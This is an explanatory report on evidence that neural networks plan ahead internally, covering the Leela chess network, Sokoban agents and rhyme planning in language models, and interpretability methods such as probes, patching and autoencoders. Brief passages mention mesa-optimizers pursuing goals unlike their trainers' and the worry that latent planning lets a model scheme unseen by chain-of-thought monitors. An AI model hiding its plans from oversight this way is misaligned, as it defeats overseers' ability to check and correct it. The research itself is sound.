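# Learned lookahead inside neural networks: evidence of planning without written reasoning

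## What it means for a network to look ahead

Learned lookahead is the ability, which some neural networks acquire in training, to compute information about future moves or words and use it to choose the current one. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. In training, a program runs the network on examples, scores the outputs, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the scores. The people who build a network choose the examples and the scoring, but they do not choose the method the trained network uses to get its answers, and they usually do not know what that method is.

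A conventional chess program looks ahead because its programmers wrote a procedure that tries out moves and rates the results. The networks in this report have no such hand-written procedure. Training shaped them to give good moves in a game or likely next words in a text. It is reasonable to expect that they only recognize familiar patterns, but whether they do depends on what happens inside them.

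### One pass through a transformer

Most of these networks are transformers, the design behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which in a language model are words or pieces of words. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the transformer in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, where each of the board's 64 squares is a token. The full engine combines this network with a hand-written search, but the paper studies the network alone. A forward pass is one run of an input through all of the network's layers, and it produces one output, such as a move or the next token.

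At the start of the pass, the network turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector. Every layer then does two things to these vectors. Its attention heads carry information from one token position to another, so that the vector for a pronoun, say, can pick up something about the noun it stands for. After that, a block of artificial neurons known as an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately and transforms what it finds there. Leaving out a rescaling step, the arithmetic for one layer is short, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set it out in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*:

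h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h stands for the vectors as they enter the layer and h″ for the vectors as they leave it. The plus signs mean that a layer adds its result to what was already there instead of overwriting it, so the vector at the end of the pass is the original token vector plus every layer's contribution. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running total, the residual stream, as a communication channel. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it, but the stream itself does no computing. If an early layer adds the information that a rook can reach a certain square, that information stays available to all later layers unless one of them removes it.

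A network's activations are the numbers it computes at each layer and position. Researchers say that a network "represents" a future move when some pattern in its activations corresponds to that move. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that responds to one recognizable concept, such as a particular rhyme word.

The layers run in a fixed order. Layer 9's output can feed layer 10, but it cannot return to layer 3 for more work. Leela's network has 15 layers and the language model GPT-3 has 96, however hard the input is. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), a theoretical paper on language models, states that within one pass, information travels at most as many steps as there are layers. A transformer can therefore do a large amount of work in parallel, on every token at once, but only a limited amount in sequence.

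That restriction matters whenever one step needs the result of another. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model that has not memorized the answer must identify Texas before it can identify Austin. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found both steps inside a single pass of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, alongside a shortcut that leads directly from Dallas to Austin. Planning also involves steps that depend on each other. Finding the best reply to a move requires first working out the board position after that move, and each further move adds another step. The number of steps that fit into one pass varies with the network and the task.

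### Three ways to find the same chess move

In one puzzle that Jenner and colleagues gave to Leela, White's only winning move puts a knight on g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White then moves a rook to h4, giving checkmate.

A network could choose the knight move by a reactive rule, which links a pattern on the present board to a move. For example, the rule might favor jumping to g6 whenever the enemy king stands in the corner, a rook can reach the h-file, and a knight can reach g6. The network could learn this rule because the jump tended to win in similar training positions, and could apply it without computing anything about the rook's later move to h4. Jenner and colleagues give the fork as a more familiar case. A knight that attacks two pieces at once is often well placed, and a network could learn to favor forks from their geometry alone.

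A network looks ahead when it represents future moves and uses that information to evaluate the current one. For example, a chess network might score a knight move highly because its activations encode that a rook will later land on h4. This counts as lookahead even if the network considered only that line of play.

A network can look ahead without searching, because search also requires it to generate several possible continuations, evaluate them and compare them. In the puzzle, a network that searches would follow the knight move to checkmate, follow some other first moves to positions where White has no win, and pick the knight move because it led to the best result.

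All three methods play the knight to g6, so an observer who sees only the move cannot tell them apart. Testing more positions only partly solves this. Suppose the observer adds a black bishop that guards h4. The pattern around the king is unchanged, but Black can now take the rook when it arrives. A network with the crude rule above would still give up its knight, while a network that looked ahead to the rook's arrival could notice the problem. But training may also have produced a finer rule with an exception for guarded squares, and a large network can hold a great many rules and exceptions. With enough of them, it would play like a calculating player in nearly any position that someone thought to try. A mistake also does not prove that a network is merely reactive, since it may have looked ahead along the wrong line.

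Some researchers have accepted behavior as the test anyway. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained agents on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. They reasoned that an agent that plans should cope with new layouts, learn from relatively little data, and do better when given extra time to compute before its first move. Their agent did all three. They also asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planning program almost perfectly.

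Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) use a stricter definition than the behavioral one in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, which examines an agent of the same design. They point out that planning-like behavior may come from other mechanisms that happen to work well in the environment under study. They count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts, and they looked for each of these in the agent's activations. The behavioral definition may be enough for someone who only wants Sokoban levels solved, but it does not identify which computation produced the moves. One needs to know that to judge how a network will act in situations unlike those of the tests.

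### Optimization in training and optimization in use

Optimization produces both purely reactive networks and networks that search. Training searches the space of possible weights and keeps changes that improve the score. This is selection-time optimization. The trained network may or may not also perform run-time optimization, which means searching, while it operates, for actions that score well by some internal criterion.

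Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, illustrate the difference with a bottle cap. The cap is very good at keeping water in a bottle because a designer searched through possible objects and chose one that worked, but the cap itself runs no procedure. They also use evolution, though only as an analogy. Most organisms, such as plants, carry out heuristics that natural selection favored. Humans do this too, but they also pursue their own goals by working out courses of action with no precedent in their evolutionary past, such as building computers. A person who decides not to have children may be meeting their own goals even though they are doing badly by evolution's standard.

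The analogy shows why it matters which kind of network training has produced. A reactive network relies on responses that scored well in training, and these may stop working in unfamiliar conditions. A network that optimizes at run time, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer, could still pursue its learned criterion effectively in those conditions, and that criterion may differ from the one its trainers used. They stress that the label depends on a network's internal structure and not on its behavior, a distinction the chess puzzle also illustrates.

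The AI company Conjecture makes a related distinction in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. Direct optimization chooses an action by assessing particular courses of events, while amortized optimization learns a mapping from inputs to solutions. The near-perfect imitator that Guez and colleagues imagined could use amortized optimization, with most of the computation done in training and little done when it chooses a move. In situations similar to those in its training, its moves would be just as good as a direct optimizer's.

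### Plans that no one writes down

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text, the chain of thought, may include an explicit plan that a person or a monitoring program can read. In latent planning, the plan is in the model's activations and does not appear in its output. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) note the worry that a model might use latent planning to scheme, or covertly pursue its own aims, without alerting anyone who monitors only its text.

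Besides making reasoning visible, the chain of thought carries results from the network's late layers back to its early ones, because each token the model writes becomes part of the next input. For a transformer, this is the only way such results can reach the early layers again, as Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) stress in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Reasoning that needs a long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text at some point, although a short plan does not have to.

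A latent plan can span several passes. A language model runs one pass per token, so a line of verse takes perhaps ten, and attention gives each pass access to the activations from earlier positions as well as to the words. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a couplet that opens "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before the model had produced any word of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. The model then wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". On their account, the candidate words arise in the pass at the line break, and later passes use them.

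In forward planning, an internal representation of "rabbit" causes the model to produce that word some tokens later. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words in between, such as the "like a" that leads up to an animal. Hanna and Ameisen use the term "latent planning" only when both occur.

By storing a plan, a network can choose a goal in one pass and use it to guide many later passes. This does not lift the limit on sequential steps, because a layer can use only what lower layers have computed at earlier positions, so the stored information still moves only up through the network. Planning across passes is also harder to study. Barez and colleagues point out that most current methods trace the computation behind a single token, and that behavior that spans many tokens remains difficult to analyze.

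An earlier pass can also leave behind useful information that isn't part of a plan. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) separates two explanations. Under pre-caching, the model computes something at one position because it will be useful at later positions. Under the "breadcrumbs" explanation, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and this happens to help later too. Experiments with the small model GPT-2 pointed mostly to breadcrumbs, while larger models showed more pre-caching. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports that in Google's Gemma 2, pre-cached features contributed less to predicting words up to five tokens ahead than features that serve the next token directly. An upcoming word can therefore be readable from the activations even if the model did not prepare for it.

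Game-playing agents like those trained on Sokoban are recurrent, meaning they keep an internal state and update it repeatedly with the same weights. The agent that Bush and colleagues studied has three layers and runs through them three times for every move in the game, then carries its state over to the next move. Results from the last layer feed back into the first layer at the next step, which a transformer can manage only by writing tokens. Such an agent could begin a plan on one move and revise it over later moves without producing any text for an observer to read.

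Chess networks, Sokoban agents and language models thus differ in where they could represent a plan and how much room they have for it. What have researchers found inside them, and how much do the findings show about whether systems that seem only to react are optimizing internally at run time?

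## How researchers test for internal lookahead

Researchers can read a network's activations to see whether they contain information about a future move or word. They can also change the activations and see whether the output changes. Reading is usually easier, but a network can hold information that it never uses, so the strongest evidence for lookahead comes from combining the two.

### Reading future moves with probes

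A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict one piece of information from a network's activations. They run the network on many inputs, save the activations at a chosen layer and position, and label each example with that information, such as the rhyme word the network went on to write. They then train the probe to predict the labels, leaving the network unchanged, and test the probe on new examples.

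The simplest kind is a linear probe. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, a study of how language models complete rhyming couplets, use this one:

probabilities = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the activation vector, W and b are numbers learned in training, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The probe can do little more than weigh the numbers in h and add them up, so if it predicts the rhyme word well, h must already contain information about that word in an easily accessible form.

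A bilinear probe compares the activations at two positions. Jenner and colleagues used one on Leela to predict where the player's following move would land, such as the rook's arrival on h4 in the puzzle described earlier. The probe starts from the square t where the current move lands and gives every square y on the board a score. Leaving out a constant, the score is:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t)

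The vectors h_y and h_t are the activations on the two squares, U and V are learned matrices, and the dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The square with the highest score is the prediction.

A probe might work out the future move itself instead of reading it from the network. A chess position contains everything needed to find the best line of play, so a powerful enough probe could do this from any encoding of the board. To check, Jenner and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on a copy of Leela with random weights. That probe found the right square 15% of the time, compared with 92% for the probe on the trained network, so most of the latter's success depends on something Leela learned. Leela may have learned to represent the future move, or it may have learned general features, such as which squares are under attack, from which a probe could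 infer the move.

Ordinary text is a useful comparison in tests of language models. Ma and Rui trained probes to predict the token eight places ahead in general writing, and the probes did no better than guesses based on word frequency. The probes did far better on couplets, where the rhyme word was also about eight tokens past the line break.

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023), an early study of this kind, tried to recover the tokens after the next one from single activation vectors in GPT-J-6B, a 28-layer language model. The best method transplanted the vector into a run on an unrelated prompt, which the researchers had trained to draw the information out. For example, a vector from the end of "Madison Square Garden is located in" should lead the model to write "New York City" even though the new prompt does not mention the arena. At the best layers, this method recovered later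 tokens with more than 48% accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a baseline built from counts of adjacent tokens. Two design choices made the task easier. The researchers tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, and they supplied the tokens in between, so "New" was already in the input when the model had to produce "York".

### Why decoding a future word is not enough

A probe can predict a model's future outputs even if the model does not plan ahead. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, because the current number determines all the later ones. But the model only has to add two each time. It does not need to represent 12 in advance, and it does not output 6 in order to reach 12. Whenever later outputs follow regularly from the current one, activations that encode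 the current output will also predict the later ones. Probes can also pick up information that the network does not use.

The information may come from pre-caching, in which the model computes it for later use, or it may only be breadcrumbs left over from predicting the next token. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* separates these explanations by changing how models are trained. In ordinary training, an error on a late word adjusts the computation at that word and at earlier words whose activations fed into it. The adjustment at earlier words encourages a model to prepare, and "myopic" training removes it. A myopic model can still read its earlier activations, but its training has not rewarded it for storing information there for later use. If it predicts text much worse than a normal model, then pre-caching matters.

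The paper first applies this test to an artificial task. A two-layer transformer sometimes had to apply a sine function to each of ten earlier inputs and add up the results. This is easier if the model computes each sine when its input arrives instead of leaving all ten until the end. The normally trained model learned to compute them early, and probes could read the values from its activations. When the sum was required 30% of the time, its error was 0.003. The myopic model's error was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

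The results on natural text were very different. A normally trained GPT-2 reached a loss of 3.28 (lower is better), a myopic one reached 3.40, and a version that could not use earlier positions at all reached 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of looking back at earlier text, although its training had never rewarded preparation. For this reason, the paper favors breadcrumbs as the explanation for a model of this size. Even pre-caching is not planning, because the stored sines are intermediate results in a calculation, and the model does not use them to choose a goal or a way of reaching one.

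Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, draw a much stronger conclusion from probes. They trained small nonlinear probes on activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The probes predicted six properties of the coming response:

- its length
- the number of reasoning steps
- which animal would appear in a story
- which multiple-choice answer the model would give after explaining itself
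- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct
- whether its stance on a factual claim would match the truth

The probes beat their baselines across eight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, including on prompts from other datasets. Dong and colleagues concluded that models plan part of their response as soon as they have processed the prompt. Under their definition, a successful probe is enough to establish "response planning". They left open whether the representations influence what the model writes.

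In the tests by Dong and colleagues, the models always chose their most likely next token, so the prompt fixed the whole response. A question that calls for an essay tends to get a long answer, so a probe that detects the type of question can predict the length even if the model has not planned one. The models were also much worse than the probes at estimating the length of their own answers. Dong and colleagues take this to mean that models plan more than they can report, but we would also expect this result if the models had no plan for length and the probes inferred it from the prompt.

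### Changing the activations

Activation patching tests whether a network uses particular information in its activations. In chess, researchers first run the network on the original position, then on a "corrupted" position with one small change that makes the winning move bad. They then run it on the original position again, but replace the activations at one layer and one square with those from the second run and let the network compute everything after that point as usual. If the network no longer favors the winning move, the original activations at that layer and square must have carried information that the output depended on.

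The choice of corrupted position matters a great deal. If it differs greatly from the original, almost every patch will have an effect, and researchers will learn little about lookahead from any of them. Jenner and colleagues generated many small changes and kept those that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but barely affected a weaker network's. They reasoned that shallow heuristics would mostly miss the importance of such changes.

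They measured the effects in log odds. If a network gives a move probability p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that number. One of their patches lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. For a move that starts at 50%, the conversion is:

starting log odds = ln(0.5/0.5) = 0

new log odds = 0 − 1.88 = −1.88

new odds = e^(−1.88) ≈ 0.153

new probability = 0.153/(1 + 0.153) ≈ 0.13

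The move's probability therefore falls from 50% to about 13%. The same fall in log odds would take a move from 90% to about 58%, so the change in percentage points depends on the starting probability.

Hanna and Ameisen used patching to check one of the six properties that Dong and colleagues had studied, the choice of animal in a story. They gave models the opening sentences of children's stories and asked for a next sentence that introduced an animal. Probes again predicted the animal well in some models, including Llama-3 8B, which Dong and colleagues had also tested. Hanna and Ameisen then paired prompts that led to different animals and replaced the activations at one prompt's last token, in every layer, with those from the other. If those activations determined the animal, the model should have switched to the other prompt's animal, but it did so less than 10% of the time in every model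 tested. In most cases the animal did not change at all.

This is good evidence that the activations the probes read do not determine which animal appears. It doesn't rule out a plan spread over several positions, because the patch left the rest of the prompt unchanged and the model could still use it. The patch also worked somewhat better in Llama-3 8B than in the other models, and nobody has run the same check on the other five properties. Hanna and Ameisen's second reason for doubt is that the text before the animal rarely prepares for it. For example, one model wrote of "a small, curious fox", but those adjectives would fit many other animals.

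In ablation, researchers remove a component, such as a feature or a single attention weight, by setting it to zero, then measure how much the output changes. They need a comparison because any damage to a network might make it worse. When Jenner and colleagues zeroed one attention weight in Leela, they compared the effect with that of zeroing the other 4,095 weights in the same attention head. Hanna and Ameisen compared their chosen features with an equal number of random features that were active at the same position.

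A large drop in performance when researchers set a component to zero shows that the network depends on the component, but not what the component represents. Some of the damage may also come from putting the network in an unfamiliar state, since the component may never be zero in normal use. A small drop is hard to interpret as well, because other components may carry the same information. Patching has this problem too. In one of the models that Ma and Rui studied, patching single attention heads had no measurable effect on the rhyme, but patching five together often changed it.

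Steering adds something to the activations. A typical version is:

new h = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

Δ is the direction to add, for example the difference between the vectors associated with "mouse" and "rabbit". The double bars denote a vector's length, and α sets how strongly Δ is applied. If researchers steer a model with Δ at the end of one line of verse and the next line ends in the new rhyme, then Δ can control a word several tokens away.

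Steering results can be hard to interpret because the researchers have put the model in a state it might never reach by itself. Strong steering can also make a word more likely everywhere. Hanna and Ameisen found that steering too hard made models produce the target word where it did not fit, or produce only that word. Steering is more convincing when the model writes a sensible line that leads up to the new word, and when steering equally hard in a random direction does not have this effect.

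### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph starts from one output and traces the features that contributed to it, so researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for and where, as they do with probes and patches. Researchers used such a graph to find the "rabbit" and "habit" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The first step is to find features that people can understand. Individual neurons can respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers train a transcoder to stand in for each of the network's MLP blocks:

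z = f(W₁h + b₁)

MLP output ≈ W₂z + b₂

The transcoder turns the MLP's input, h, into a much longer list of numbers, z, and uses z to approximate the MLP's output. The function f and the training keep nearly all entries of z at zero for any given input. Each entry is a feature, which is ideally active for only one concept. The transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen used for the Qwen-3 models have 163,840 features per layer. To label a feature, researchers look at the texts that activate it most strongly and the words it makes more likely.

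To build the graph for a given input, researchers replace the MLPs with transcoders and add a correction for the transcoders' errors, so that the output stays the same. They also hold the attention patterns and the rescaling steps fixed at their original values. Each feature then affects later ones by simple multiplication and addition, so a program can calculate every direct effect exactly. Researchers drop the weak connections to make the diagram readable. For the input "Someone who handles financial records is", one such diagram shows a feature for "accountant" activating a feature for saying "an", which raises the probability of "an" as the next word.

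Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph does not show why the model attended to one word and not another. The corrections have no labels, and transcoders can miss features. Hanna and Ameisen found features for small numbers more often than for large ones, and could not tell whether the models lacked the large-number features or the transcoders had failed to capture them. Researchers therefore treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it by ablating or strengthening the features in the original model. The method also takes a lot of compute. Ma and Rui compare training the transcoders to a second training run, so they used probes and patching instead.

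### Natural language autoencoders

A newer method produces descriptions in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. The first, the verbalizer, receives one activation vector and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the vector. Training reduces the reconstruction loss:

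L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

In this formula, h is the original vector, z is now the written description, and AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. E is the average over many activations and descriptions. To make the loss easier to interpret, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare it with the loss from always predicting the average activation. On the resulting scale, 0 means no better than that prediction and 1 means a perfect reconstruction. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

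These descriptions are useful for studying lookahead because they can mention a future word that no one asked about. Researchers can then edit a description, for instance by changing "rabbit" to "mouse", run both versions through the reconstructor, and steer the model with the difference between the two vectors.

The main problem is that the descriptions contain false claims, known as confabulations. Given a text about Korean royal records, the verbalizer named a historical source that did not appear in it. The loss does not directly penalize such errors, and a wrong name from the right period can still help the reconstructor get close to the original vector. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation, and that the description may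 still be wrong about what the activation does.

Experiments support this argument. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a model acting as a monitor had to pick out the true description of an activation. It succeeded in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other activations. When the alternatives were fluent copies of the true description with one, two or four claims falsified, it succeeded only 56% to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), Lek, Xia and colleagues checked four publicly released autoencoders and found that the source text failed to support, or contradicted, more than 75% of the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions. When Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders, confabulation increased as reconstruction improved, whereas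 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate in theirs.

These figures do not measure how often a reported plan is wrong, because Lek and colleagues compared claims with the text the model had already read. A correct claim about a word it was about to write could therefore count as unsupported. The verbalizer is also a capable language model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it could infer things the activation does not encode. This is a particular risk for lookahead, because if the activation encodes a poem about a carrot and a line ending in "grab it", the verbalizer might produce "rabbit" even if the activation does not encode that word.

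Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions' broad themes were more reliable than their details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at several neighboring tokens. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) improved accuracy substantially by adding a short final training phase in which a judge model rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. But when they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. For now, a description that mentions a future word is best treated as a hypothesis to test by intervening on the model.

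### Stricter tests for a plan

Hanna and Ameisen answer the objection to decoding by stating the two parts of latent planning as exact conditions. For a model that has read n tokens and represents some token or concept t, they are:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to output t at position n + k, where k is greater than 1, so t comes later than the very next token.
- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write a context that licenses t, meaning words that make t fit when it arrives.

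The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" illustrates the difference between forward and backward planning. A model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and if removing that representation stops it from writing "Austin" later, that would be forward planning. But the model would write "is" whether or not it knew the capital, so the representation probably doesn't affect the words in between. In the accountant example, the choice of "an" over "a" depends on the word that follows, so an "accountant" feature that leads the model to write "an" is evidence of backward planning.

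Backward planning is harder to test in a line of verse because many different words could lead up to the same rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen steer a model toward a new rhyme, let it write the line, and remove the last word. They then check whether the model, still steered, reaches the new rhyme more often from this line than from the line it originally wrote. It should do so if the steering shaped the earlier words to suit the new rhyme.

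Ma and Rui are more concerned with where a plan is located. They say that a layer and position hold a planning-compatible representation if a probe can decode the coming rhyme word there substantially better than at other positions. They call the same place a causally active planning site only if patching it, which means replacing its activations with those from a run heading for a different rhyme, shifts the output substantially toward that rhyme.

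A probe can find information at a position even when patching that position barely changes the model's output. The line break comes right after the first line's last word, and attention may copy information about that word's sound into the line break's activations. A probe would detect the copy even if the model later used the information at the word itself instead. In most of the larger models they tested, Ma and Rui found that the rhyme was readable at the line break but patching there had almost no effect.

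A causally active planning site is close to what Hanna and Ameisen call forward planning, but it also identifies where in the model the plan is held. It can be less specific about the planned word, since the patch may transfer only a rhyme sound and leave the word to be chosen later. Finding such a site does not establish backward planning, because the patch can change the rhyme even if the earlier words were not chosen to suit it. A model could also pass all of these tests with only one candidate rhyme, so none of them shows that it searches among alternatives.

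## Lookahead in the chess network Leela

In June 2024, Jenner and colleagues reported that the network in Leela Chess Zero represents a move it will make later and uses it to choose its current move. Later studies of lookahead in chess networks build on this paper, and some repeat its tests. Chess is well suited to studying lookahead because engines much stronger than the network can supply the correct line of play, so researchers know in advance which future move to look for inside the network, which is rarely possible with ordinary text.

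### The network and its training

The version of Leela in the paper has 109 million parameters, about as many as the smallest GPT-2. It has 15 layers with 24 attention heads each, or 360 heads in total. Each square's vector has 768 numbers. Every square can receive information from every other square, whereas a token in GPT-2 can receive information only from earlier tokens.

A square's starting vector encodes the piece that stands there. It also encodes which other squares some piece could reach from there in one move, so the network does not have to learn the geometry of piece movement from scratch. At the end of the pass, the network gives every possible move a score. For a move from square s to square t, the score is:

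score(s → t) = S(h_s) · T(h_t)

The vectors h_s and h_t are the final activations on the two squares, and S and T are small learned networks. A softmax over the legal moves turns the scores into probabilities, known as the policy output. A separate value output estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The score for moving a rook from d4 to h4 depends only on the final vectors at d4 and h4. Jenner and colleagues guessed from this that the middle layers might also store information about a future move on the squares it involves.

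The full engine uses both outputs in Monte Carlo tree search, which Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) describe in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. The search explores possible continuations from the current position, using the policy output to choose which moves to try and the value output to rate the positions it reaches. It visits moves more often if they have a higher policy probability or better results, and the engine plays the most-visited move.

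These visit counts are also what the policy output learns to predict:

target(m) = N(m) / N_total

loss = −Σ target(m) · log p(m)

N(m) is the number of visits to move m, N_total is the total for all moves, and p(m) is the probability the network gives to m. If 540 of 600 visits went to one knight move, training would push the network toward giving that move a probability of 90%. The value output learns to predict the result of the game. The network that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from searches guided by an earlier Leela network. *Chessformer* (2026), a paper on a later Leela design, describes this kind of training as distilling a search-assisted network into another network. According to the paper, producing the training games typically takes hundreds of network evaluations per position.

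Training therefore rewards the network for matching in a single pass what a search found with hundreds of passes. Internal lookahead would help, but so would a large store of patterns, as in the amortized optimization described earlier. The training targets contain only probabilities for the current move and the result of the game, so if the network represents later moves, it learned to do so without direct training on them.

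The policy output plays well even without search. A bot that used only the policy output of a slightly smaller Leela network reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, which is far above most amateurs but below the best human players.

### Choosing puzzles and altered boards

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, in each of which only one move wins or keeps the advantage. Each puzzle comes with its principal variation, the best sequence of moves for both sides. They count each side's turn as a separate move, so in the puzzle described earlier, White's knight to g6 is the first move, Black's pawn capture is the second, and White's rook to h4 is the third.

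Early experiments on ordinary tactics puzzles gave noisy results and often small effects. Jenner suspected that pattern matching was enough to solve many of them. The researchers therefore brought in a much weaker network, with only 390,000 parameters, and kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

- The weak network gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at most 10%.
- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%.
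- The weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%.

The first condition removes puzzles that simple heuristics can solve. Lichess's own difficulty ratings may not identify these puzzles, because they measure what is hard for people rather than for a network. The second condition lets the researchers know which line to look for, because when Leela fails a puzzle, it may have looked ahead along any of many wrong lines. The third condition ensures that there is a single third move to find. If Black had two good replies, White's next move would depend on which one Black chose.

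About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set. Sandmann and colleagues later applied the same criteria and got 23,601.

The researchers also used the weak network to choose the altered boards for activation patching. For each puzzle, they generated a few hundred boards, each with one small change: they added or removed a pawn, or moved some other piece to an empty square. They kept a change only if it lowered Leela's probability for the winning move to less than 10% and lowered the weak network's log odds for that move by at most 0.2 (for example, from a probability of 10% to about 8%). Adding an enemy pawn that attacks the knight's landing square would usually fail this test, because the problem is obvious enough to lower the weak network's odds too much.

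They also discarded changes that made the position much better for the solver, because these often just created a more attractive move, such as capturing a queen. From the remaining boards, they picked the one that changed the weak network's move probabilities least.

The researchers set these thresholds after looking at a few puzzles and did not adjust them to get stronger evidence of lookahead. But they decided to filter with a weak network after seeing unclear results without that filter. The filtered puzzles are therefore useful for detecting lookahead if it exists, but they don't represent chess positions in general.

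Leela normally receives the last eight board positions, so an altered board would have needed an invented history. Jenner and colleagues also trained the network a little further so that it no longer relied on the history. The adjusted network was as strong as the original.

### The square where the rook will land

In the example puzzle, the black king is on h8 and White's knight gives check from g6. Black has to take the knight with the h-pawn, which opens the h-file. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 for checkmate. The altered board differs from the original only at h6.

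Jenner and colleagues patched one square in one layer at a time and measured how much the log odds of the knight move fell. In an early layer, patching h6 had the largest effect, as expected, because the two inputs differ only there. In a late layer, patching g6 had the largest effect, also as expected, because the network computes the knight move's score partly from the final vector on g6.

The most important square in a middle layer was h4, which would make sense if the network stores information there about the rook's later move to that square. The network's design does not explain the result, because no piece moves to h4 on the current turn and the vector on h4 does not enter directly into the score for the knight move.

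The same pattern appeared in the average over all the puzzles. At layer 10, patching the third move's target square (the square where the piece lands) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88. For comparison, the researchers took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves. These effects averaged only 0.55, a fall that would lower a move's probability from 50% to about 37%.

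This is a demanding comparison, because the 0.55 comes from picking the most important of 61 squares separately for each puzzle. In an interview with Filan (2024), *38.3 - Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner argued that the comparison makes it unlikely that third-move targets are simply squares that matter in almost any attack, such as those near the enemy king.

The effect varies a lot around the average. Jenner told Filan that some puzzles showed basically no effect, even after all the filtering. The researchers examined some of these by hand and thought they could explain them, but Jenner acknowledged that such explanations might not convince readers.

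Patching the squares of the second move, Black's reply, had no comparable effect. Black's reply may have been too obvious in these puzzles to matter, or hiding Black's best reply from the network may not make White's first move look worse. The paper does not settle this question.

In the published version of the paper, Jenner and colleagues also measure the effects on the value output, using the log odds of winning, and find similar results. This shows that the interventions change the network's estimate of who is winning as well as its choice of move. It is not independent confirmation, since the same 15 layers feed both outputs.

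### Attention heads that connect the moves

In a transformer, information stored at h4 can influence the choice of a move to g6 only if attention carries it to g6. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each attention head in turn and found that head 12 in layer 12, which they call L12H12, had a much larger average effect than any other.

An attention head has a table of weights, A, that sets how much each square receives from every other square. Before a final learned transformation, the head's result at g6 is:

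result at g6 = Σ A(g6, y) · v_y

The sum runs over all 64 squares y, and v_y is the information the head takes from square y. The term for h4 carries information from the rook's future square to the knight's landing square. The paper describes this as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one. In 29.8% of puzzles, this connection had the largest weight of all 4,096 in the head.

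The researchers then set only this weight to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, enough to take a move from 50% to 18%. That is a large effect for one of the about 1.5 million attention weights the network uses in one pass. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. The head's position in the network also fits the patching results, in which the third move's target square was important around layers 10 and 11 and the first move's target square mattered most after layer 12.

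In most puzzles, though, the fall was smaller than 1.5. L12H12 is probably one of several routes by which information about the third move reaches the first.

Other heads appear to work out what the third move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues looked through attention patterns by hand and found 22 heads that connect squares the way a knight moves, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. They left out kings because few of the puzzles began with a king move, pawns because different heads seemed to handle pawn moves and pawn captures, and queens because the network seemed to treat them mainly as a combination of rook and bishop.

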